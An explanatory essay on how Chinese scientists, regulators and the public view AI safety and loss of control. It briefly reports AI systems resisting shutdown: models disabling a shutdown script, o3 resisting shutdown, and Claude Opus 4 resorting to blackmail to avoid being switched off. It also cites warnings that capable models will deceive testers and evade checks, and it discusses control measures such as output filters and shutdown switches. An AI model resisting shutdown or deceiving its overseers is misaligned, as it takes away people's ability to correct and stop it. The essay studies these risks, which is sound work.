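# Chinese views on AI safety and the obstacles to US-China cooperation on AI risk

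## Who speaks about AI safety in China, and what do they mean by it?

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced AI. Some researchers in both countries think AI systems could one day escape human control, and some of them want the two governments to work together to prevent it. In China, most of the people who argue this publicly are professors, and many of them also advise the state. They work under regulators who have worried at least as much about what chatbots tell the public as about loss of control. The Chinese word for "safety" covers both concerns, so foreigners often misread what these researchers mean.

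On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI risk at the Capitol in Washington. His guests there included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scholars joined by video: Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), and Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University. The livestream ran for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already criticised the invitation to the Chinese guests. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with scientists, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported.

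The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains the claims that matter most here. Zeng argued that a perfectly safe AI may be impossible, so the task is to "maximize the level of safety before we move up". He also called AI a mirror, because his institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for every one. Xue said that international efforts had so far been inadequate because the risks are uncertain, governance moves more slowly than technology, and geopolitics keeps the leading AI countries apart. All of these claims need testing, though some need translating first.

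### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers keep apart. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "Not all *anquan* is the same"), explains the difference by the direction of harm. Safety is about whether a system will hurt its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings will hurt the system. If a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian because its vision software is poor, that is a safety problem. If an attacker breaks into the car remotely, that is a security problem, though it may soon become a safety problem too. A Chinese engineer would ordinarily call both *anquan* risks.

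Because *anquan* means both safety and security, the engineering field called "security-informed safety" becomes *anquan*-informed *anquan* in literal Chinese. The British government announced a change of priorities when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but ordinary Chinese vocabulary can barely convey the difference. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese researchers to keep *anquan* for safety and to use *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding and protection, for security. He would leave the names of existing laws and standards unchanged, so the ambiguity will last for some time.

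In politics, *anquan* has a still broader meaning. Decoding China's *Security* explains that the primary goal of national security (*guojia anquan*), as China officially conceives it, is to protect the Communist Party's rule. Rules on AI *anquan* can therefore cover political speech. For example, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from TC260, the country's standards committee for cybersecurity, lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. But the list opens with content that violates "socialist core values", and the first item under that heading is incitement to subvert state power. The standard's own English title uses "security", but its American translators chose "safety", reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents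 rather than sabotage. Their choice is defensible, but it leaves English readers unprepared to find incitement to subversion first on the list.

The same committee also uses the word as Tegmark and Krueger do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, a guidance document from September 2026, aims to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It describes reports of models that were ordered to shut down but disabled the shutdown script and kept working.

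In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the pledge as showing a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputed this reading. It argued that the pledge probably reflects a Party-led idea of safety that puts political security first, since ten of the seventeen companies had also contributed to the TC260 standard.

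The overlap shows that the companies knew the official rules on content, but that is not enough to support China Media Project's argument. A company can work under both meanings of *anquan* at once, as TC260 does, so knowing the rules doesn't establish what the companies meant in the pledge. Checking which harms a document names is a better test. It also helps readers avoid treating every Chinese mention of AI safety as censorship and so missing the passage about the shutdown script.

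### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a system that lets a model carry out a task in many steps, for instance by running programs and searching the web, with little or no human help.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Zeng told Sanders that it depends on whether people hand decisions to the AI and whether they can still perceive when and how to step in. If a system processes information too fast for anyone to follow, people may be unable to tell when or how to step in, even if the system has no ill will. Zeng insists that today's systems have no will or understanding and are only powerful information processors. He thinks that people who forget this are already in danger.

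*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though Tegmark told the panel that companies are openly trying to. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be the extreme case of loss of control, but operators can also lose control of much weaker systems.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it was released in 2026, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer change the safeguards on copies that other people run or cut off those users, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.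 TC260 acknowledges that others may remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no single update can repair every copy. Chinese developers reply that openness also helps defenders, because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt the models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) in The Straits Times.

### Who can decide what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has more direct power over AI companies than any other body in this debate. It writes binding rules, often jointly with ministries, and it can hold up a launch because a company must file its model with the CAC before it can lawfully release it to the public.

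TC260 writes technical standards and guidance that specify, for example, how many test questions a developer should put to a chatbot and how many answers must pass, but it cannot close a service. Its standards matter because they support the filing process, and its Framework 3.0 matters because TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance. Companies and scholars help write the rules but cannot issue them. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard included DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, Tsinghua University and the institute that employs Zeng.

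Everyone else on the list advises, tests or convenes:

- **CAICT**, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a government think tank close to the industry ministry. It evaluates models and helps to organise voluntary commitments by companies.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** is a state-backed research centre that also evaluates AI systems.
- **Beijing-AISI**, Zeng's institute, does work like that of a national safety institute, but for the city of Beijing.
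- **Concordia AI** is a Beijing consultancy that brings Chinese and foreign experts together. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped to write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. It has no official powers.

Chinese AI evaluations cover both meanings of *anquan*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that Chinese institutions test models both for outputs that might damage the country's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. It adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

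### A safety institute without a building

Foreigners often mistake the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) for a regulator. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. China attended the summit but had no such institute. A year later, an international network of these institutes met in San Francisco with ten founding members, not including China. It remains unclear whether the members had shut China out or China had failed to settle on a candidate, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

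During 2024 new institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several groups seemed to be bidding for the national role. The outcome was a coalition of eight existing institutions, which its founders presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues point out that this spared the government from having to choose a single group. Beijing-AISI is not a member, although Zeng's other employer, the Institute of Automation, is.

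CnAISDA has very little power to make decisions. At its launch, its main function was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and it showed few signs of testing models in its own name. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, while the British institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the association, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government she meant. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

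In July 2026, CnAISDA gathered more than 70 people in Shanghai, including members of British and American delegations, for a closed-door discussion of how to test frontier models. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), published by the Institute for AI International Governance, describes CnAISDA as "representing China". The institute co-hosted the meeting and belongs to Tsinghua, a founding member of CnAISDA, so the phrase is better evidence of the association's ambition than of its legal standing.

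### What a professor's warning is worth

The five scholars who appear most often in this debate cannot issue rules, but all have ties to the state. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on the national committee on AI governance, as SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) records. He has also briefed the United Nations Security Council. Xue is closer to the centre of government, as an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. He also runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua's AI school, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Zhou Bowen became known in this debate as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he was in charge of both building models and studying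 their risks. Xiao Qian, whose background is in diplomacy rather than computing, is deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for international security, which Fu leads and which has long held unofficial talks on AI with American think tanks.

What Chinese academics say about AI safety partly reflects the government's views. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China and as frequent advisers to senior leaders. They also note that university presidents are generally Party officials, who keep research in line with national goals. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi, and that debate among intellectuals helps shape it.

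Some of Xue's language also appears in official documents. He told Sanders that China practises "agile governance", by which he means quick and imperfect rules that officials revise often and enforce, where they can, through cooperation with companies. TC260 lists agile governance among the principles of Framework 3.0. In 2021 a committee that Xue chaired called for AI to stay under human control at all times, and five years later TC260 made the same demand in nearly the same words. The overlap shows that his vocabulary is well within what the state accepts. It does not prove that he wrote the policy, since he could just as easily have picked up the language from officials.

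Zeng told the panel that "we should stop superintelligence", because nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep it safe. But TC260, in the same framework that warns about loss of control, calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Zeng's call for a halt shows that a scientist in China can hold this view and keep his official posts, but not that Beijing intends to act on it.

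## How widely do Chinese experts share the fear of losing control of AI?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists share Zeng's fear and have said publicly that AI could escape human control. A small group of scientists first began to worry about this in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA. But a government think tank ranks this danger below data leaks from chatbots, and most students polled at China's two leading universities do not see AI as a threat to humanity. The average Chinese AI researcher's view is harder to establish because surveys of researchers have mostly covered other topics.

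### The scientists who warn

Zeng gave one of the bluntest warnings in July 2023, when he told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt. In a March 2024 interview with Concordia AI, Zeng said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He also signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

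Andrew Yao gave a more specific warning in June 2025, reported by the South China Morning Post: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Deception would make models harder to control because people keep control largely by testing a model and correcting the faults they find. If the model can hide its faults during testing, people won't know what to correct. Yao has also signed joint statements on AI risk with Western scientists.

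Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Logogram traces his views back to a 2015 article in which he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain" and was mostly hopeful about it. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It listed models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. Huang also signed the 2023 pause letter. But by mid-2025 he was saying that people should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear for fear of its sharpness. He has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, but doubted this would happen. Logogram points out that his own academy has produced little safety research.

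Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks people are already losing control of AI. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard neural networks are to steer, and his examples of present dangers were biased algorithms and deepfakes. Elsewhere he has said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines need restrictions. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

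Logogram thinks it unlikely that such warnings are meant to impress foreigners, because most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. This is a good argument about Huang and Zhang but a weaker one about Zeng, who made his best-known warnings to the Security Council and to an American senator. The argument also doesn't rule out vanity. Logogram suspects that some experts, especially those who came to AI safety late and have done little work on it, take it up to join a global class of far-sighted technologists.

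### Xue Lan's three risks

Xue Lan gave his fullest recent account in an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. It appeared at the end of July 2026, so his audience was domestic and official. He divided AI risks into three classes:

- **Misuse**, when people turn AI to malicious ends.
- **Loss of control**, which he called "the most concerning".
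- **Systemic risk**, by which he means AI's effects on different parts of society.

Xue said that misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

Xue also said that more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause. Asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer yes or no. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, and said nobody could then know how capable the system would become. When the interviewer remarked that this would take human beings out of the loop, Xue replied, "That is a stage that must be avoided."

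Xue's claim that loss of control has already begun may not refer to what Zeng meant at the United Nations. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control. The ordinary word, *shikong* (失控), can describe a machine that stops following its rules or its users' wishes, or people who can no longer steer it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction would fit the first, looser sense, as would Zhang's unruly neural networks. A Chinese expert can therefore say that loss of control is happening now without predicting extinction.

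Some legal scholars also share the more extreme fear. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in an academic journal in 2025 that future superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have legal authority to suspend the development of particular high-risk technologies.

### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, the think tank close to the industry ministry, is much less alarmed. On 24 November 2025 it published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by governance priority. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, CAICT scores each risk on its severity, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. Severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they do less damage but happen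 often. AGI-related loss of control gets "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and considers the technology immature. CAICT still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This is a ranking of what to work on first, and CAICT does not dismiss the danger. Xue and CAICT may agree about how bad loss of control would be. But the method gives remote catastrophes lower priority. An immature technology is usually unlikely to do harm soon, so scoring both likelihood and maturity nearly counts the same consideration twice. And if the harm is human extinction, even a small probability could outweigh many data leaks.

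CAICT's estimate of likelihood is also less well founded than the ranking suggests. In another report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (roughly, "Research Report on AI Safety Governance", January 2026), CAICT acknowledges that the probability of some AI harms, such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons, is difficult to calculate. The report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs to avoid being switched off. Yet it says that attention worldwide has moved from broad risks to those that hold back industry. It covers superintelligence only briefly. It notes that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice and cites an October 2025 statement by scientists about the risks, but its closing passage places AI that surpasses human intelligence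 in the distant future.

The report is a better guide to official thinking than a professor's speech because its authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, lists these affiliations and also notes that CAICT's safety tests had narrowed. The April 2024 tests covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT has since announced a broader version of the tests with a category for frontier risks.

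The ranking may already be out of date. In September 2026, TC260 wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. TC260 did not say how likely loss of control was, but its description is hard to reconcile with CAICT's view ten months earlier that the problem was well beyond the near term.

Even so, there is little sign that officials have become alarmed as quickly as the experts. In November 2025 Zeng co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises. The report discussed loss of control and threats to human survival, but according to AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

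People who think the whole fear is exaggerated are harder to name. The bluntest are anonymous respondents to a survey that Zeng's centre ran in 2023, some of whom called large models overrated and worries about them "meaningless". Among named experts, Huang comes closest with his remark about the spear, but he takes the danger seriously. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, that Chinese entrepreneurs discuss AGI timelines much less than Americans do and care more about useful, profitable products. He noted that the central government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Saying little about AGI is weak evidence that someone doubts the danger. But people who think the danger is remote have little reason to give speeches about it, so the public record probably underrepresents sceptics.

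### What the surveys asked

Zeng's most quoted finding is that 91% of Chinese respondents supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI. It comes from *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), published soon after the pause letter by CLAI and CAIEG, two research centres that Zeng directs. The centres surveyed 566 people anonymously online, and 90.81% supported an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" that would be compulsory for every large model used in social services. Henshall (2023), in a TIME profile of Zeng, presented this as a survey of the Chinese public.

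The respondents were well informed about AI. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, 92% already knew about giant AI models and 85% had used products based on them. The question did not mention loss of control or catastrophe, so a respondent who feared only fraud or leaks of private data would also have had good reason to say yes. The figure shows that this group wanted rules, but it is little evidence of why.

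People who worked on large models were more willing to accept rules than to pause their work. Among them, 81% backed the compulsory framework, but 46% opposed a pause in training. These percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people, so they are rough. Across the whole sample, 33% supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect.

In April 2024, Corvino and Li polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities (*Survey*, 2024). Of these students, 17% expressed worry that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race" and 64% did not. The students also ranked AI last in a list of possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

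American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. The students' answers depended a good deal on the alternatives offered. When the list contained only AI risks, existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance. The students differed more clearly from Americans on the pause, which only 35% of them supported, compared with about 60% of Americans in a 2023 YouGov poll.

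The best evidence of the general public's views is CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). The centre surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025, with quotas for age, sex, region and urban or rural residence, and asked how threatening each of 17 security challenges was to China. About 30% rated "uncontrolled" AGI and superintelligence a high or very high threat, and 38% rated it low or very low. By comparison, 60% rated competition with the United States a high or very high threat, and 42% rated online disinformation that way. Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth by average score, far below competition with the United States but above nuclear war and terrorism.

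A substantial minority of the Chinese public takes loss of control seriously, but few people rank it as their top concern. Tse mentions another survey, taken after the release of ChatGPT, that helps explain how this concern coexists with enthusiasm for the technology. Respondents thought AGI could threaten human survival but wanted China to develop it anyway, because they believed the risks were largely controllable.

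### Why is China so optimistic?

Chinese respondents were the most optimistic in the world in January 2022, when 78% told the pollster Ipsos that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Corvino and Li give the American figure as 35%. Chinese respondents remain enthusiastic, with 83% saying they are excited about AI (Ipsos, 2026).

Xue attributes this to history. He told People's Daily that Europe and the United States lived through the earlier industrial revolutions, and that the often painful adjustments remain part of their collective memory. The same technologies were mature by the time they reached China, so Chinese society has no such memory.

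This explanation is weak because China's own industrialisation was also painful. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In the late 1990s, state-owned companies laid off tens of millions of workers. Many of them are still alive, whereas Britain's Industrial Revolution is beyond living memory. Xue could reply that Chinese people blame these disasters on policy rather than machines. That may be right, but it would mean that their attitude to technology depends on what they blame for the suffering, rather than on whether they suffered.

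Comparison with other Asian countries partly supports him. India and Thailand also industrialised late, and in the Ipsos poll 79% of Indians and 77% of Thais were excited about AI. But 63% of Indians and 61% of Thais were also nervous about it, a much higher share than in China, so late industrialisation may go with excitement about AI but not necessarily with less worry.

Tse prefers an explanation based on more recent memory. His parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s, and in their lifetime China's income per head has grown more than 140-fold, while extreme poverty has fallen from about 88% in the early 1980s to almost nothing. People who have seen this, or heard about it from their parents, tend to expect good things from technology and government. The CISS survey gives a small reason to doubt this, because respondents over 60, who saw the most growth, were the most cautious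 about China's future strength, though that question was about national power, not AI.

Chatbot use cannot have created the optimism, because the 78% result is older than ChatGPT. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89% of online Chinese adults use AI tools, but usage has nearly doubled since 2024. Using the tools also does not mean trusting them, since 79% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway.

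Confidence in the state seems a better explanation. Of the students Corvino and Li polled, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. The researchers note that optimists about AI in other countries tend to want less regulation. People who expect the government to step in when something goes wrong have less reason to worry, which fits the belief that even AGI is controllable. The students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have pushed them toward supporting regulation, the politically safe answer. But a 2022 American poll found 82% support for regulation without any such pressure, so the students may well have meant it.

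Growth and confidence in government are therefore a more plausible explanation than the industrial memory Xue cites, but the surveys don't show why people hold their views.

### How to read a collection of quotations

MIRI's memo, last updated in October 2026, is the most convenient English collection of Chinese warnings about AI. It ranges from Zeng and Yao to statements by Xi Jinping. Its stated purpose is to show that China wants to coordinate, and every entry is encouraging. The memo quotes TC260's framework on recursive self-improvement but omits its statement that innovation and development come first. It also omits CAICT's ranking. It lists Xue as one of three scientists worried about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI", but the only remark it quotes from him is a complaint that international agreements are fragmented.

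Even a handful of such speeches by prominent Chinese scientists is enough to refute Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. But no number of speeches can show what share of Chinese experts agrees with them, because whoever collects the speeches decides which ones to include. Logogram's essay has the same limitation and acknowledges that it chose Huang, Zhang and Zhou Bowen because they were among the most vocal. Someone who wanted to argue that China doesn't care could just as easily select CAICT's ranking, the students' 17% and the silence of the AI Plus plan.

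A list of experts' views can mislead by the period it covers as much as by what it leaves out. Huang would count as a supporter of slowing down if the list recorded only his signature on the pause letter in 2023, but as an opponent if it began in 2025.

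## What would it mean to put safety before capability?

Even scientists who fear losing control of AI disagree about how fast to develop it. Zeng Yi wants developers to make AI as safe as they can before they build anything more powerful. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory want safety and capability to improve at the same rate. The difference matters most when a company is ready to train a stronger model but doesn't yet know how to keep it safe. Zeng and at least four other prominent Chinese figures have also endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it.

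### Zeng's argument

Zeng explained his reasoning to Sanders in two answers, both in the transcript that Pekingnology published. Together they make an argument in three steps:

1. Nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical way to do it.
2. Results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing suggest that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI is 100% safe.
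3. Developers should therefore give up on perfect safety and "maximize the level of safety before we move up".

He had been blunter two months earlier, in an interview with a People's Daily commentator that China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). He said that developers should not lower a model's guardrails for fear of losing capability, and that slowing down a bit was better than risking an irreversible disaster. He also expected today's main method of teaching AI human values, training models on people's feedback, to fail for superintelligence.

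The claim about missing evidence is the strongest part of the argument, stronger than the mathematical claim. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also says that scientists must still determine how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

### What Gödel and Turing proved

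Zeng was referring to a plan by the German mathematician David Hilbert, who hoped in the 1920s to base all of mathematics on a fixed set of axioms. The axioms would never lead to a contradiction (consistency), they would be enough to prove or disprove every mathematical statement (completeness), and a mechanical procedure would determine whether any given statement followed from them (decidability).

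Gödel showed in 1931 that this could not work. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and is simple enough for a machine to list, there are statements about numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from it, and nobody can use it to prove its own consistency. Zeng told Sanders that consistency "does not hold", which overstates the result, because Gödel did not find a contradiction in arithmetic.

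Turing dealt with decidability in 1936, through what is now called the halting problem. Suppose a checker could correctly predict whether any program would eventually stop or run for ever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

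Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from stopping to behaviour in general. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into the two groups. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates why with a program that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The program is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution, so a checker that could judge all such programs could also settle all such puzzles. One version looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

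*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. It describes a program that harms people only after some other program stops. A method that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore also tell whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, and Turing had proved that no general method can solve it.

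### Proving that one program is safe

It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Turing and Rice ruled out a method that works for every program, but a developer needs a proof for only one. For example, we can show that a program that prints "hello" once and then exits will halt, even though the halting problem has no general solution.

Engineers have done this for useful software too. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Linux, another operating system, has a verifier that checks small add-on programs before they run in the system's core. As Pérez-Acle explains, it accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are in fact safe. The theorems make some such rejections unavoidable, but they don't undermine the proofs for the programs it accepts.

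Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same point about AI. They accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI will always behave as intended. But developers can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. In the paper's simplest design, a second program checks every output from the model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The proof is then easy, because none of the model's outputs are released without passing the check.

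Zeng also concludes too quickly that a 100% safe AI cannot exist because nobody can prove that an AI is 100% safe. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that looks for an exception will never open the safe, even if nobody ever finds a proof. The theorems show only that no method could recognise every 100% safe AI.

A stronger version of Zeng's case concerns AI that rewrites its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but concedes that engineers can verify one fixed system at one moment. They could then refuse any rewrite that doesn't come with its own checkable proof. The theorem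 therefore doesn't rule out lasting safety, but achieving it this way would mean giving up some capability, because many harmless improvements would be blocked.

These limits might rarely matter for ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But every checker that took a shortcut failed on programs written to defeat it, and only running the program for the full time limit worked. This should worry anyone who hopes to test a superintelligence, which might look for gaps in whatever test it faces.

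### Why proof is harder for AI

A better reason to doubt that anyone will prove AI safe is that nobody knows how to specify what the proof should show. The seL4 team had a precise specification to check the code against. A specification for a safe general-purpose AI would have to rule out fraud, bad medical advice, help with weapons and harms that nobody has thought of yet. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty with their filter. If the judge approves a dangerous output, the filter will let it through even though the proof holds.

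A proof about harm also needs a mathematical model of the world, because harm depends on what happens after the AI answers. The same explanation of a chemical reaction can help a student or a poisoner. Nobody has a complete model of how people will use an answer, and a proof based on an incomplete model covers only what the model includes.

Agents make this harder still. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, but an agent runs the model again and again, and there may be no guarantee that it will stop. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps, which guarantees that the agent stops but rules out long tasks.

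Max Tegmark, who sat on the Capitol panel with Zeng, nonetheless thinks proof is the right goal. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) argues that ordinary guardrails only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. He wants systems for which the laws of physics make the harm impossible. A valid proof holds however clever the adversary is, while a test covers only what the testers tried. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, so people could let a powerful AI search for the proof and trust only a simple program that checks it.

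This is persuasive for narrow claims. Engineers may be able to prove that an agent cannot send data outside a given network, even if they cannot prove that it will never hurt anyone. Pérez-Acle suggests phrasing requirements as things a program must visibly do, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. An observer can confirm that the program has done this, but cannot confirm by watching it that it will never do something forbidden.

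A Chinese journal article, *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, proposes a similar division, with advance proof reserved for problems that a procedure can settle. For the rest, it recommends controls on running systems, including isolation, human approval, the ability to undo changes and an emergency shutdown switch.

Zeng's policy does not depend on the mathematics. If nobody has evidence that a superintelligence would be safe, that is a reason not to build one yet, whether or not safety can be proved in principle. The mathematics could even weaken the case for the policy. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* also concludes that 100% safe AI is impossible, but argues that anything less is not good enough when human survival is at stake. On that view, making AI as safe as possible and then increasing its capability would still be reckless.

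### The AI-45° Law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, December 2024), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, recommends that developers improve AI safety and capability at about the same rate. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, a system that improves equally in both moves along a 45° line. The "law" is a recommendation to stay close to this line. It allows some deviation "within a defined range", but the paper gives no figure for the range.

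Yang, Zhou Bowen and their colleagues think that AI is already far below the diagonal. They call this "crippled AI", meaning systems that are powerful but fragile. Developers add most safeguards only after building a model and finding its faults, and each safeguard tends to address one kind of attack. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, reveals only some of them. Filters often make a model less useful, and people can remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

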